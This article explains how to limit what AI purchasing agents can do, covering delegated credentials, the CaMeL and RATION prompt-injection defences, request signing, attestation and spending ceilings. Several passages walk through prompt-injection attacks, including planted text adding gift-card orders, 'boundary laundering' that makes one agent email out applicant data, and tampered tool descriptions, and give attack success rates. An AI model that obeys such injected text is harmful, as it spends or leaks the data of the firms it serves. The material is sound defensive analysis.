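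They argue that limits written in a prompt are one-sided. A traveller can paste a card number into an agent's instructions and ask it to stay within a budget, but the booking site doesn't receive the budget and can't enforce it. In their design, the site stores the card and applies an explicit spending limit. The credential can also state what an agent is unable to do. They imagine a text-only agent that logs into a telemedicine portal as a physician, can't process a video in the patient's record, and produces a diagnosis without it. If the credential had listed this limitation, the portal could have requested a human review. This is a proposed design, and its value depends on how many services read the credential.

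### Authority that passes through several agents

OAuth has a gap when one agent calls another. For example, the purchasing agent might ask its paper-buying sub-agent to arrange delivery, and the sub-agent might then call a courier's agent. The courier needs to know whether the manager's authority covers the booking and whether each agent in the chain passed on only part of its own authority.

A macaroon records each added restriction, but checking the macaroon requires the key *K*. If the firm gave *K* to the courier, the courier could create its own tokens. A chain of public-key signatures avoids this problem if all the companies agree on a format and on what each restriction means.

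OAuth's token exchange standard, published in 2020, lets an agent trade its token for one meant for the next service. The new token can list the agents that acted earlier, but the list is for information only. The standard requires services to base access decisions on the token's main claims and the current actor. The receiving service can therefore see the list, but it has no proof that each exchange narrowed the agent's authority, because that depends on the authorisation server that issued the new token.

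The Model Context Protocol's latest roadmap (2026) says that the protocol's authorisation assumes a person who approves access in a browser. But more and more callers are agents running on cloud computers, often while the user is away, and some delegate narrower authority to sub-agents. Developers now tend to give these agents pasted API keys and long-lived tokens. In coming releases, the maintainers plan to define a standard path, built mostly from existing parts: token exchange, a way for a cloud program to use the identity its host already gives it, and a signed grant with which a company's login system vouches for a user to another service. They also plan to finish support for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, which ties a token to a private key so that a copied token is useless without the key. These changes would give servers a common way to recognise an agent, but the services involved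 would still have to decide what narrower authority means for a paper order or a courier booking.

### A handle is a name

When MCP dropped sessions in July 2026, servers needed another way to keep track of things like a half-filled shopping basket. They now return a handle, such as "bsk_a1b2c3", which the model includes in later calls. A post on the release describes the model's ability to pass handles from step to step as a benefit (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

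The Model Context Protocol's tool specification warns that, for servers that authenticate callers, "a handle is a name, not a capability." Having a basket's handle therefore doesn't give an agent permission to use the basket, and the server has to check the caller's permission on every call. Alexander (2026), in *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles*, compares a handle to the ID of a Google document, which appears in web addresses and browser histories while a separate list controls access. Handles end up in chat logs, in prompts to sub-agents and on other people's screens, so their secrecy is a poor basis for security.

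A server without authentication can check only the handle, so the handle becomes a bearer token. Alexander recommends giving such handles at least 128 bits of randomness, so they are practically impossible to guess, and having them expire.

The protocol's security guidance suggests storing each handle with the ID of the user who created it. This stops a stranger from using a stolen handle, but it doesn't distinguish the purchasing agent from its sub-agent if both call with the same user's credentials. Giving the sub-agent a single basket ID therefore doesn't confine it to that basket, so the sub-agent needs its own token with narrower permissions.

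### CaMeL: separating the plan from the data

These tokens all limit what an agent can do, but none records why the agent is doing it, so the gift-card order and the paper order carry the same token. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues address this problem in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) with CaMeL, a system that keeps text from outside sources away from the model that decides what to do.

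*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) traces the design to a pattern by Simon Willison that uses two language models. If the manager asks for the cheapest printer paper, a planning model sees only that request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches three product pages, has a quarantined model extract the prices, and orders from the cheapest supplier. The quarantined model has no tools. A custom interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the firm's policy before every tool call. CaMeL's term for the labels on these values is "capabilities", although they travel with the data and an agent doesn't present them to a service.

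Hidden text on a product page can't add a gift-card order, because the planning model wrote the program before the page was fetched, and the program contains only one order, for paper. The text might still make the quarantined model report a false price, so the program picks a more expensive supplier. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. A policy can also stop some attacks on the data, for example by refusing any delivery address that came from a web page.

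Researchers usually test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks in which some of the material contains planted instructions. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, against 84% for an undefended one. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also describes task performance as comparable. In later reruns, CaMeL still stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) reported that, with GPT-4.1, CaMeL cut the share of successful attacks from 62.5% to 0.2%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 86.0% to 42.5%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which used an adapted version of the released code, reported that none of 629 attacks succeeded but that the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks.

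The setup may account for some of the difference. The planning model writes code to handle a tool's output before seeing any, so it needs to know the format in advance. AgentDojo's tool descriptions don't give the format, so Peters-Gill and colleagues, like the original team, had to add it. The model matters too. In their tests on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5.

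### When CaMeL agents call each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that agents individually protected by CaMeL can be unsafe together. They asked three agents to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, an orchestrator wrote the summary, and a notification agent sent it. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address. The database agent and the orchestrator followed their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as its user's request and added a step that emailed the data out.

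The team calls this boundary laundering. It is an instance of Hardy's confused deputy problem, with the notification agent as the deputy. They prove that if any agent in a group can receive untrusted data, and agents may mention earlier results when they instruct each other, then some ordinary request will let that data shape another agent's plan.

The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. The first is the instruction, which goes to the receiving agent's planning model and may not depend on any tool's output. The second is a set of variables holding everything derived from tools, which the receiving agent's program can use without its planning model reading them. The interpreter enforces the split and keeps the labels attached to the data.

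They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks for each of five models. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individually protected agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, the extension lowered task completion by another 3.2 points, or 0.85 points for the two strongest models.

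GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without help from CaMeL. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from this, because attackers who adapt have succeeded against every frontier model included in larger tests. But the result means that this benchmark can no longer measure how much security CaMeL adds to the best models.

### RATION: limits taken from the request

A plan fixed in advance suits a request such as "buy the cheapest paper" but works less well when each step depends on the result of the last. Du and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Perplexity, let the agent plan freely but restrict what it may do in total.

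In the RATION system, a language model reads the user's request before a task begins and turns it into rules. If a manager writes "one order of paper from Northside, $150 at most", the rules fix the supplier, cap the amount of each order and allow a single order. The system adds a list of tools that similar tasks have needed, and thresholds for the number of calls, the number of calls that change something, and the amount of text processed. By default, it sets each threshold at the level that 95% of earlier, harmless runs stayed below. An ordinary program with no language model then checks every call. It blocks calls that break a rule from the request or use an unlisted tool. When the agent crosses a threshold, the program holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider and raises the threshold by 50%.

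Du and colleagues compared this with CaMeL and twelve other defences on four benchmarks. Each cell gives the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of tasks completed when there was no attack:

| Benchmark | No defence | CaMeL | RATION |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% / 86.0% | 0.2% / 42.5% | 0.0% / 83.6% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% / 68.3% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 1.4% / 63.3% |
| ASB | 46.8% / 77.8% | 19.0% / 44.8% | 0.0% / 80.0% |
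| DTap | 38.7% / 80.7% | 28.4% / 68.7% | 16.5% / 80.4% |

CaMeL completed none of the open-ended tasks in AgentDyn, which require an agent to revise its plan as it goes. On DTap, the newest and hardest of the four benchmarks, about one attack in six still got past RATION.

Most of the protection comes from the user's request. On AgentDyn, rules about single calls cut the rate of successful attacks from 53.7% to 22.4%, and adding totals taken from the request cut it to 9.1%. The tool list and the thresholds provide the rest of the protection. The thresholds need a record of earlier runs, which in the experiments came from the same benchmarks, so a firm with a new kind of task would start with weaker thresholds.

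Up to 15.7% of attacks optimised against RATION succeeded on DTap's telecom tasks, compared with 6.4% of the standard attacks. Most of the successful optimised attacks tampered with tool descriptions, which RATION treats as trustworthy. Restoring trusted descriptions before each run cut the rate to 1.2%. Without a similar safeguard, a firm that connects its agent to servers run by strangers can't rely on their tool descriptions.

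RATION's totals also cover only one task at a time. Ten separate requests for $150 of paper could each stay within their own rules but together exceed the firm's limit of $1,000 a week.

### Tokens for one exact action

The keyed hash that ties a manager's approval to one order limits authority to a single purchase. *Insuring Every Action* (Chen, 2026) describes a system built on the same idea. The language model never holds credentials for a database or a payment API and can only propose actions. A separate program converts each proposal into a standard form, estimates how much money could be lost if the action went wrong, and reserves that amount from a shared budget. The program then issues a signed token that authorizes only that action.

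The token contains a hash of the action, an expiry time, the maximum the action may draw from the budget, and a hash of the facts the decision relied on. If the purchasing agent gets a token for a $145 order and the supplier raises the price to $160 before the order goes through, the facts no longer match the hash and the token is void. The program then has to price the order again or take a safer option, such as referring it to a person. Two agents that share a budget can't both spend the last $100, because the program reserves the money in a single indivisible step.

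Splitting an order into five smaller ones shouldn't let an agent exceed its budget either, since the program is supposed to recognise the pieces and count them against the same budget. Recognising them requires rules written for each kind of business, and a clever enough split may not match any of them. In a live trial, three models proposed changes to a real database through the system. With a small budget, the system prevented losses for all three, though some models were more persistent than others in submitting proposals after a refusal.

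Chen states that the design only partly addresses prompt injection. If planted text leads the model to propose a gift-card order, the program prices it like any other order and issues a valid token if the total is within the budget.

### Who writes the policy

Most of these systems would still let through the $80 order for the wrong toner, because a token can prove that the agent had permission to place the order but not that the firm needed the toner.

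Tighter rules catch more mistakes, but someone has to write them. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with no policies beyond the fixed plan, because choosing among the many possible policies would have been arbitrary. Their figures for completed tasks therefore don't include any reduction that a real firm's rules would cause. South and colleagues propose that users state permissions in ordinary language and that software translate them into rules an auditor can read. RATION has a model do much the same for every request. In a check of 100 tasks, the models sorted each one into a suitable category, which is much easier than deciding what "office supplies" covers.

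An office-supply shop may well sell gift cards. The firm could exclude them by restricting the agent to a list of products, but somebody would have to update the list, and the agent would fail to buy paper when the supplier changed its product codes. A category such as "stationery" needs less upkeep, but the supplier decides what belongs in it. The manager could check the translated rules once, when the agent is set up, which takes far less attention than approving forty orders a week. However, a mistake in those rules would apply to every order until someone noticed it.

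## Proving which agent is calling and who answers for it

A supplier can apply rules to the firm's agent only if it can tell the agent's orders from everyone else's. Suppose the firm rents its purchasing agent from a company called AgentCo, which runs it on cloud computers, and the agent orders $145 of paper from the web shop of one supplier, Northside. AgentCo may describe the agent as "verified", but that word can refer to any of four claims:

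| Claim | Evidence for it | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This key signed the request | a valid signature | who has the key, and whether someone copied it |
| This operator runs the agent | the operator publishes the key on its own domain | whether the operator is honest, and whose instructions the agent follows |
| This principal answers for the agent | an identity check, linked to the agent or the order | whether the principal wanted this order, and will pay |
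| This software is running | a signed report from the computer's hardware | what the software will do next |

Evidence for one claim is weak evidence for the others. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) similarly distinguishes between the identities of a model, an agent set up in a particular way, a running process and delegated authority. It warns that people who confuse them choose tools that solve the wrong problem.

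### How an agent signs a web request

Websites have long recognised automated visitors by their network address or by the name their software sends. Anyone can copy the name, and a cloud company's customers may share addresses or inherit them from one another. A client can instead sign chosen parts of a web request using HTTP Message Signatures, a standard published in 2024 as RFC 9421. Web Bot Auth applies this standard to crawlers and agents. The current draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), specifies which parts to sign and where a website can find the key to verify the signature.

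For the paper order, AgentCo could sign these fields:

| Field | Value | Required by the draft? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| site | northside-paper.example | yes, or the full address |
| address of the signer's keys | https://agentco.example | yes |
| created and expires | 10:00:00 and 10:01:00 | yes |
| key ID | a hash of the public key | yes |
| tag | web-bot-auth | yes |
| method and path | POST, /orders | no |
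| Content-Digest | a hash of the order itself | no |
| nonce | a random value for this request | no |

The agent's software combines these fields into one text and signs it with AgentCo's private key. It sends the signature in one header, a list of what the signature covers in a second, and the address of AgentCo's keys in a third.

Northside fetches AgentCo's public keys from a fixed path at that address, or uses a stored copy, and picks the key that matches the key ID. It rebuilds the text from the request and uses the key to check the signature against that text. It also checks the expiry time and compares the Content-Digest with a hash of the order it received.

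Northside must look up stored keys by key ID and address together. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at attacker.example, and Northside stores it. The attacker then signs a request with that key but gives AgentCo's address. If Northside searches its stored keys by key ID alone, the signature verifies and Northside attributes the request to AgentCo. AgentCo can't detect this, because Northside never fetches AgentCo's list.

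### Replay and stolen keys

The draft's minimum signature covers the site but not the path or the content. Anyone who obtains a signed request, for instance from a carelessly kept log, can reuse its signature at the same site until it expires. A signature made for reading a product page could be attached to an order for $180 of gift cards. Meunier and Major leave the content out of the minimum because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and hashing every request body would slow agents down. An agent that buys things should also sign the method, path and content.

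Even a signature over the whole order doesn't stop someone from sending the order twice. Giving the signature a short lifetime helps. The draft recommends at most 24 hours, and a sample OpenAI request in Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures* is valid for one hour. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for many websites, suggests about a minute because it doesn't check for repeated nonces. A minute is still long enough to buy the paper again, so Northside has to keep a list of used nonces, like the list of used approvals on the firm's own server. It must check and record each nonce in one step, or two copies that arrive together could both pass.

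Nonces don't help against a thief who has AgentCo's private key, and the draft has no way to revoke a key. AgentCo can remove the key from its published list, but each website keeps accepting the key until its stored copy of the list expires, which takes up to a day with the settings in the draft's example.

### Where the standard stands

Unlike RFC 9421, Web Bot Auth is unfinished. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group for it in October 2025. The group's charter, in *WG Action* (2025), set April 2026 as the date for submitting the specification for approval. The group did not adopt Meunier and Major's draft as a working document until 1 September 2026.

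Companies have deployed it anyway. Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its requests and that Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents, signs its browser traffic. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network. Google signs only some requests and advises websites to keep using network addresses as their main check. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta began signing some requests from its Muse agent around 12 October, but few carry a signature so far. Northside therefore learns almost nothing from a missing signature about whether a visitor is a person, an honest agent or an attacker.

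The charter also limits the work to websites meant mainly for people. It excludes APIs and connections between agents, so it covers the purchasing agent when it uses Northside's web shop but not when it calls Northside's API. Northside could use the same technique for its API, and Sheffer (2026) circulated a separate IETF draft on HTTP signatures between programs.

### From a key to someone who answers for the order

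A valid signature connects the request to whoever controls agentco.example, but it doesn't show that AgentCo is a real company. Domains are cheap, so an operator that websites have blocked can start again with a new one. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them.

Registration can add some evidence. Cloudflare requires operators to register their keys before it treats their traffic as verified, and it has proposed lists of agents' key addresses that anyone could publish and any website could import. If Northside imported one, it would rely on whoever keeps the list.

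The signature also doesn't identify the purchasing firm. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that agents of this kind act for many users of one platform. If AgentCo signs every customer's requests with one key and a customer doesn't pay, Northside can only block all of AgentCo's customers or none. In November 2026, Cloudflare introduced a partial fix, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. Northside would still need the customer's name to send an unpaid bill to a lawyer. Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, reports that Cloudflare also announced a coalition, whose members it didn't name, to develop standards for showing whom an agent works for.

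Chan and colleagues call the missing step identity binding. It means authenticating a person or company, then linking that identity to an agent or its actions. AgentCo could check the firm's company registration when the firm opens an account, then attach the account to every order. Chan and colleagues compare this to car registration, where a number plate can be traced to a responsible person but doesn't display their name. Many existing services could provide the link through their own logins, but some logins are tied only to a pseudonym.

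The firm could also sign the order with its own key. Web Bot Auth allows several signatures on one request, so the firm's agent and AgentCo's remote browser could each add one. The two signatures would show that both keys were used, but proving that the firm had authorised the browser to act for it would require a delegation token.

Many organisations couldn't make this link even internally. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. If the purchasing agent and an accounting agent share a key, the supplier can't tell from its records which of them placed an order. Identifying the agent also doesn't settle who is liable. Otsuka and colleagues found no jurisdiction with a liability framework for autonomous agents, so Northside would have to rely on its contract with the firm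 and on general law.

### Checking what software is running

Northside might also want evidence that AgentCo is running the software it advertises. Remote attestation gets this evidence from the hardware the software runs on. A signature can't provide it, because AgentCo can use the same key with any program.

The first step is measurement. As the computer starts, each piece of software is hashed before it runs, and a protected register in a security chip accumulates the hashes:

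*r*₀ = 0

*r*ᵢ = H(*r*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*component*ᵢ))

Here H is a hash function and *component*ᵢ is the *i*th piece of software, such as the operating system or the agent program. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a value of its choice. Changing or reordering any component changes the final value.

Northside then sends a fresh nonce, and the chip returns a quote, which is a signed statement containing the register's value and the nonce. The hardware protects the signing key, and the manufacturer vouches for the key with a certificate. The nonce stops AgentCo from presenting an old quote.

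Finally, Northside compares the value with the one it expects. It could get the expected value from an auditor who has examined the program, or calculate it from published source code if the build process always produces the same file. The program can also create a new signing key inside protected memory and have its public half included in the quote. Northside then has evidence that later requests signed with this key come from the measured program.

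All of this identifies code, but an agent's behaviour depends on much more. If an attacker plants an instruction to buy gift cards in a product page, the agent reads it as data after the measurement, so the quote doesn't change. Measuring the model's weights wouldn't help, because nobody can tell from a hash, or reliably from the weights themselves, what a model will do with every input. Otsuka and colleagues make the same point about workload identity, a more common scheme that gives a running process a short-lived certificate after checking facts about it. They write that it authenticates "the container and not the content". If AgentCo calls a model that another company hosts, a quote from AgentCo's machine doesn't even cover the model.

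Attestation is more useful for the simple programs around the model. An auditor can read a short program that refuses orders above $200 and work out what it will do. If a quote shows that this program is running, and the program holds the only key that Northside accepts, Northside has good evidence that no larger order can come from that agent, without having to trust the model.

The evidence still depends on the hardware, which the party being checked often holds. In *TEE.fail* (2025), researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company extracted attestation keys from current Intel and AMD server systems with equipment costing less than $1,000. They needed physical access to the machine, which a cloud company's customer rarely has but an operator with its own servers does.

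### What the card networks check

Online shops need to tell a customer's agent apart from a fraudster's bot, and card networks already vet the companies that take part in payments. Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. Rijo notes that this protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay have the same foundation as Web Bot Auth.

Visa's specification divides the evidence into three parts. The first is a signed web request with a nonce and a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. The shop checks the signature with a public key from Visa's key store. The second is a signed object with information about the customer, such as a disguised email address or phone number, which the shop can match with an existing account. The third carries payment details, such as a card token. All three include the same nonce, so an attacker can't combine one customer's details with another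 agent's request.

This connects more of the four claims than a bare Web Bot Auth signature does. Visa's approval gives the shop reason to believe a known operator runs the agent, and the customer object lets it associate the order with a person. But the protocol doesn't measure the agent's software, and an order prompted by planted text would still pass its checks.

A shop that accepts several payment networks would have to support a separate scheme for each. PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Team With Ant on Know Your Agent Framework* (2026) reports that Ant International, the payments company behind Alipay+, said in September 2026 that it was working with both card networks on a "know your agent" framework meant to make such schemes work together. The name echoes "know your customer", the identity checks that banks must make. The collaboration was just starting when it was announced, so nobody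 can yet test how strict the framework's checks are or what happens to an operator that fails them.

Others use the phrase more broadly. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and businesses, also applies it to limits on the action itself, such as a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the customer and a way to undo the result. The briefing includes these limits because an agent in a customer's own browser may look exactly like the customer. If the agent never declares itself, an identity check can't help, but a $200 cap on the account still applies.

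### What a certificate is worth

Know-your-agent schemes will probably produce some kind of approved list or badge, and an earlier badge for websites has a poor record. TRUSTe sold a seal to websites that met its privacy standards. In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2006), Benjamin Edelman checked certified sites against results from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested websites for problems such as spyware and spam. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The gap remained when he compared only complex commercial sites.

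Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. TRUSTe did little to verify that applicants deserved trust, and a site with a bad reputation had more to gain from a seal than a well-known shop did. The same could happen with agents. If 50 of 1,000 operators were dishonest, and 40% of the dishonest ones but only 10% of the honest ones bought a certificate, 20 dishonest and 95 honest operators would be certified. About 17% of the certified operators would be dishonest, against 3% of the rest, so Northside would do better to avoid the badge.

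TRUSTe also had little reason to be strict, since the sites it judged paid its fees. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission charged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual reviews, and TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. But Edelman found that a rival seal from BBBOnLine, which had somewhat stricter requirements, was a mildly good sign that a site was trustworthy.

The certificates behind secure web connections are better enforced. Each certifies something narrow, usually only that the holder controls a domain, and outsiders can use public logs to find certificates that should not exist. Browser makers can stop accepting certificates from a company that issues bad ones. A certificate stating that "this operator is a registered company and has accepted liability for its agents' orders" could work similarly, because an outsider can check it. The claim "this agent is safe" is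 much closer to TRUSTe's. A know-your-agent scheme should at least publish how many applicants it rejects, how many operators it later removes, and how often certified agents cause losses compared with others. Researchers would need the last figure to repeat Edelman's test.

### Accountability and anonymity

Identification lets a supplier pursue a buyer who doesn't pay, and it makes it harder for one person to pose as a thousand customers. It also lets the supplier keep a record of everything the buyer looked at. Northside could notice that the firm's agent checks its prices every Monday and always buys, and show the firm higher prices. The harm can be worse for individuals. Chan and colleagues mention threats to personal safety, obstacles to whistleblowing and less willingness to express new ideas.

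These concerns split the IETF group early on. At a November 2025 meeting, the chairs set aside the detailed proposals and returned to the question of what problem the group was trying to solve, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation, that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, a shop can show it different prices or block it. Alissa Cooper questioned whether a bot's identity was a good stand-in for its behaviour, which is what website operators care about.

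Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the identity of the firm behind an agent. If AgentCo or a bank played this role, Northside would receive only an assurance that someone is behind the agent, and the intermediary would reveal the firm's name if Northside had a valid claim. Internet providers already do something similar when they give customer details to criminal investigators. But the intermediary would hold a record of many firms' purchases, which a thief could steal or a government could demand. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name and under what conditions.

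Selective disclosure avoids part of this problem by letting an agent prove one fact without revealing the rest. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an early design that has not yet had much security analysis. An organisation called an anchor checks the bot's operator, for example by confirming that it is a registered company, and issues a signed endorsement. At a new website, the bot gives a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid endorsement from that anchor, without revealing which endorsement. The proof includes a value derived from the endorsement, the website's name and the current period. This value stays the same if the bot applies to that website again within the period, so the website can refuse the second application. The value differs between websites, so they can't use it to track the bot from one to another. After accepting the proof, the website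 issues a credential valid for a fixed number of requests.

With this design, Northside could limit each visitor to 100 pages an hour without knowing who any of them are. But it couldn't block one bad visitor by name, audit what a particular bot did, or keep a record of which bots behave well. If registration with an anchor is cheap, one operator can collect many endorsements. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) summarises the choice for access to the web as "decentralized, anonymous, accountable — pick two", and notes that no widely deployed system makes the same party both anonymous and accountable. It also warns that if visitors can prove facts anonymously, such as that they have an approved device, sites can start to demand that proof.

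Both approaches are still under discussion. The agenda for the IETF (2026) group's July meeting gave 40 minutes each to signatures and the anonymous alternative. Northside doesn't need the same evidence for every request. An anonymous credential is enough when the agent asks for a price list, because Northside only needs to prevent overload. Northside does need to know whom to bill before it delivers $145 of paper on account, so the firm gives up little by identifying itself at that point. The firm should use different credentials for browsing and ordering, because if its agent signs both with the same key, Northside can connect every price check to the firm's name.

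## Rate limits, spending ceilings and emergency halts

Once a supplier knows which firm to bill, it can count the requests that firm's agents make, and the firm's own gateway can count them too. Counting matters because an agent can do a lot of harm through many fairly small requests. The purchasing agent can't spend more than $200 on one order, but placing a $200 order every second for 12 hours would cost $8.64 million.

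### The most a runaway agent can spend

Services often limit request rates with a token bucket. The tokens are counters, unrelated to access tokens. The gateway gives the agent a bucket that holds at most *b* tokens and adds *r* tokens an hour until the bucket is full. Each order uses one token, and the gateway refuses orders while the bucket is empty. An agent that has been idle can place several orders at once, but over a longer period its average rate can't stay above *r* orders an hour.

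The bucket holds at most *b* tokens at the start of any period and gains at most *rt* during it, so at most *b* + *rt* orders can pass in *t* hours. If each order costs no more than *v*, and someone halts the agent after *T* hours, then

*loss* ≤ *v*(*b* + *rT*)

Suppose the bucket holds three tokens and gains one an hour. The agent goes wrong at 8 p.m., and the manager stops it at 8 a.m. the next day. At $200 per token, the firm can lose at most $200 × (3 + 1 × 12) = $3,000.

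The weekly ceiling lowers this to $1,000. The bucket is still useful, because without it a hijacked agent could spend the $1,000 in seconds. With it, the agent can place three $200 orders at once but has to wait an hour for each one after that, so it needs two hours to reach the ceiling. A manager who notices and stops the agent after 90 minutes limits the loss to $800.

If the gateway enforces a weekly ceiling of $1,000 and resets the total every Monday at midnight, an agent can spend $1,000 just before the reset and another $1,000 just after it. Adding up the previous seven days instead avoids this. The total also has to include orders that the gateway has forwarded but the supplier hasn't confirmed. Otherwise, several simultaneous orders could all pass and together exceed the ceiling.

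### Limits per key and limits per principal

With *n* separate identities, each with its own bucket, the bound becomes *nv*(*b* + *rT*). Five purchasing agents could spend $15,000 overnight, or $5,000 if each had its own weekly ceiling. The bound returns to $1,000 only if all their orders count towards one total for the firm, and a supplier can keep that total only if it can tell that the five agents act for the same principal.

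*OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) specifies a gateway for agents' tool calls that must at least limit how many calls each combination of key and network address can make. The reference version allows each combination 240 calls in 60 seconds, so a thief using one stolen key from ten addresses could make 2,400 calls a minute. The paper recommends further limits per application, customer organisation and tool, but leaves these optional. With a limit per application, the thief would gain nothing by using more addresses.

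A shared total creates a different problem, since one faulty agent can use up the whole budget. If the paper-buying sub-agent spends $1,000 on paper by Monday afternoon, no other agent can buy toner until the following week. The firm could give the sub-agent its own ceiling of $300 within the shared $1,000.

### What to count

A limit has to be set in a unit that matches the harm it is meant to prevent. A limit of 240 calls a minute may keep a server from being overloaded, but if each call places a $200 order, it would allow $48,000 of purchases a minute. An agent can export a whole customer database in one call, so a limit on data access should count the records returned. Zhu and colleagues' gateway can also cap the range of dates that a single query covers. For e-mail, the firm should count recipients, because one call can send a message to 5,000 people.

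Money is the natural unit for limiting a purchasing agent, but even spending can be hard to measure. A $20 monthly subscription uses $20 of this week's ceiling but commits the firm to $240 a year. Some services, such as rented computing, charge by use, so the price isn't known until afterwards. For those, the gateway can deduct the highest possible price from the ceiling at the start and restore the unused part later.

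### What happens after a refusal

When a web service refuses a call for exceeding a rate limit, it normally returns status code 429, "Too Many Requests". It can add a Retry-After header with the number of seconds to wait. In the OpenPort design, the gateway checks the limit before it runs any tool and creates no draft order for a refused call, so a refusal takes little computation and leaves nothing to clean up.

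Retries can make an overload worse. Suppose a service can handle 100 calls a second and 120 new ones arrive every second. If clients retry each refused call a second later, 140 calls arrive in the second second and 300 in the tenth, although demand hasn't grown. Layers of software can multiply the retries. If the agent, its application and the supplier's client library each make up to three attempts, one order can produce 27 calls.

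Zhu and colleagues require clients that receive no Retry-After value to back off conservatively, for example by waiting longer after each refusal and adding a random delay. The random delay keeps agents that were refused at the same time from all retrying at once. A retry should also reuse the original order's identifier, so that the agent doesn't buy the same item twice. But the service can't make a client wait, and it still uses some resources to refuse requests from an agent that ignores the Retry-After header.

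An agent that has hit its weekly ceiling should get a different error code from one that has hit a rate limit, because waiting a minute won't help. OpenPort has separate codes for the two cases. The rate-limit code means the client should slow down, and the policy-breach code means it should involve a person instead of retrying blindly.

### Limits that stockbrokers must enforce

Stock markets had to contain fast, automated orders long before AI agents existed. In November 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It applies to brokers that send orders directly to an exchange or give their customers that access. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset credit or capital limit, orders of unreasonable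 price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

The rule puts these financial limits under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". In the SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), staff explain that only the broker may adjust them during the day. The broker may use software from an exchange or another company, provided the provider is independent of the customer. A broker that uses separate controls for several exchanges has to coordinate them. The purchasing firm has the same problem when three suppliers each enforce the $1,000 ceiling on their own. Staff also say that the check on an order must be automatic unless people handle the order by hand throughout.

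The SEC lets brokers decide the size of each limit, but they must be able to justify it. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the brokers' own regulatory body, lists common failings, including setting unreasonable limits and relying on a vendor's controls without understanding them. FINRA also tells firms to make sure that temporary increases revert to the original value. The purchasing firm could easily raise the ceiling to $5,000 for an office move and forget to lower it, so the gateway should give every increase an expiry date.

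### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at Knight Capital, a large US broker, lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains the failure. Knight's order router split customer orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The router's servers still held an old function called Power Peg, and new code reused the switch that had once turned it on.

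| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2003 | Knight stops using Power Peg but leaves the code in place |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that stopped Power Peg once an order was full, and doesn't retest the function |
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician fails to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers |
| 1 August, from 8:01 a.m. | An internal system sends staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", and nobody acts on them |
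| 9:30 a.m. | The market opens, and the eighth server sends orders without stopping |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven working servers, which starts Power Peg on those too |

The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold another $3.15 billion short. It later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the market access rule.

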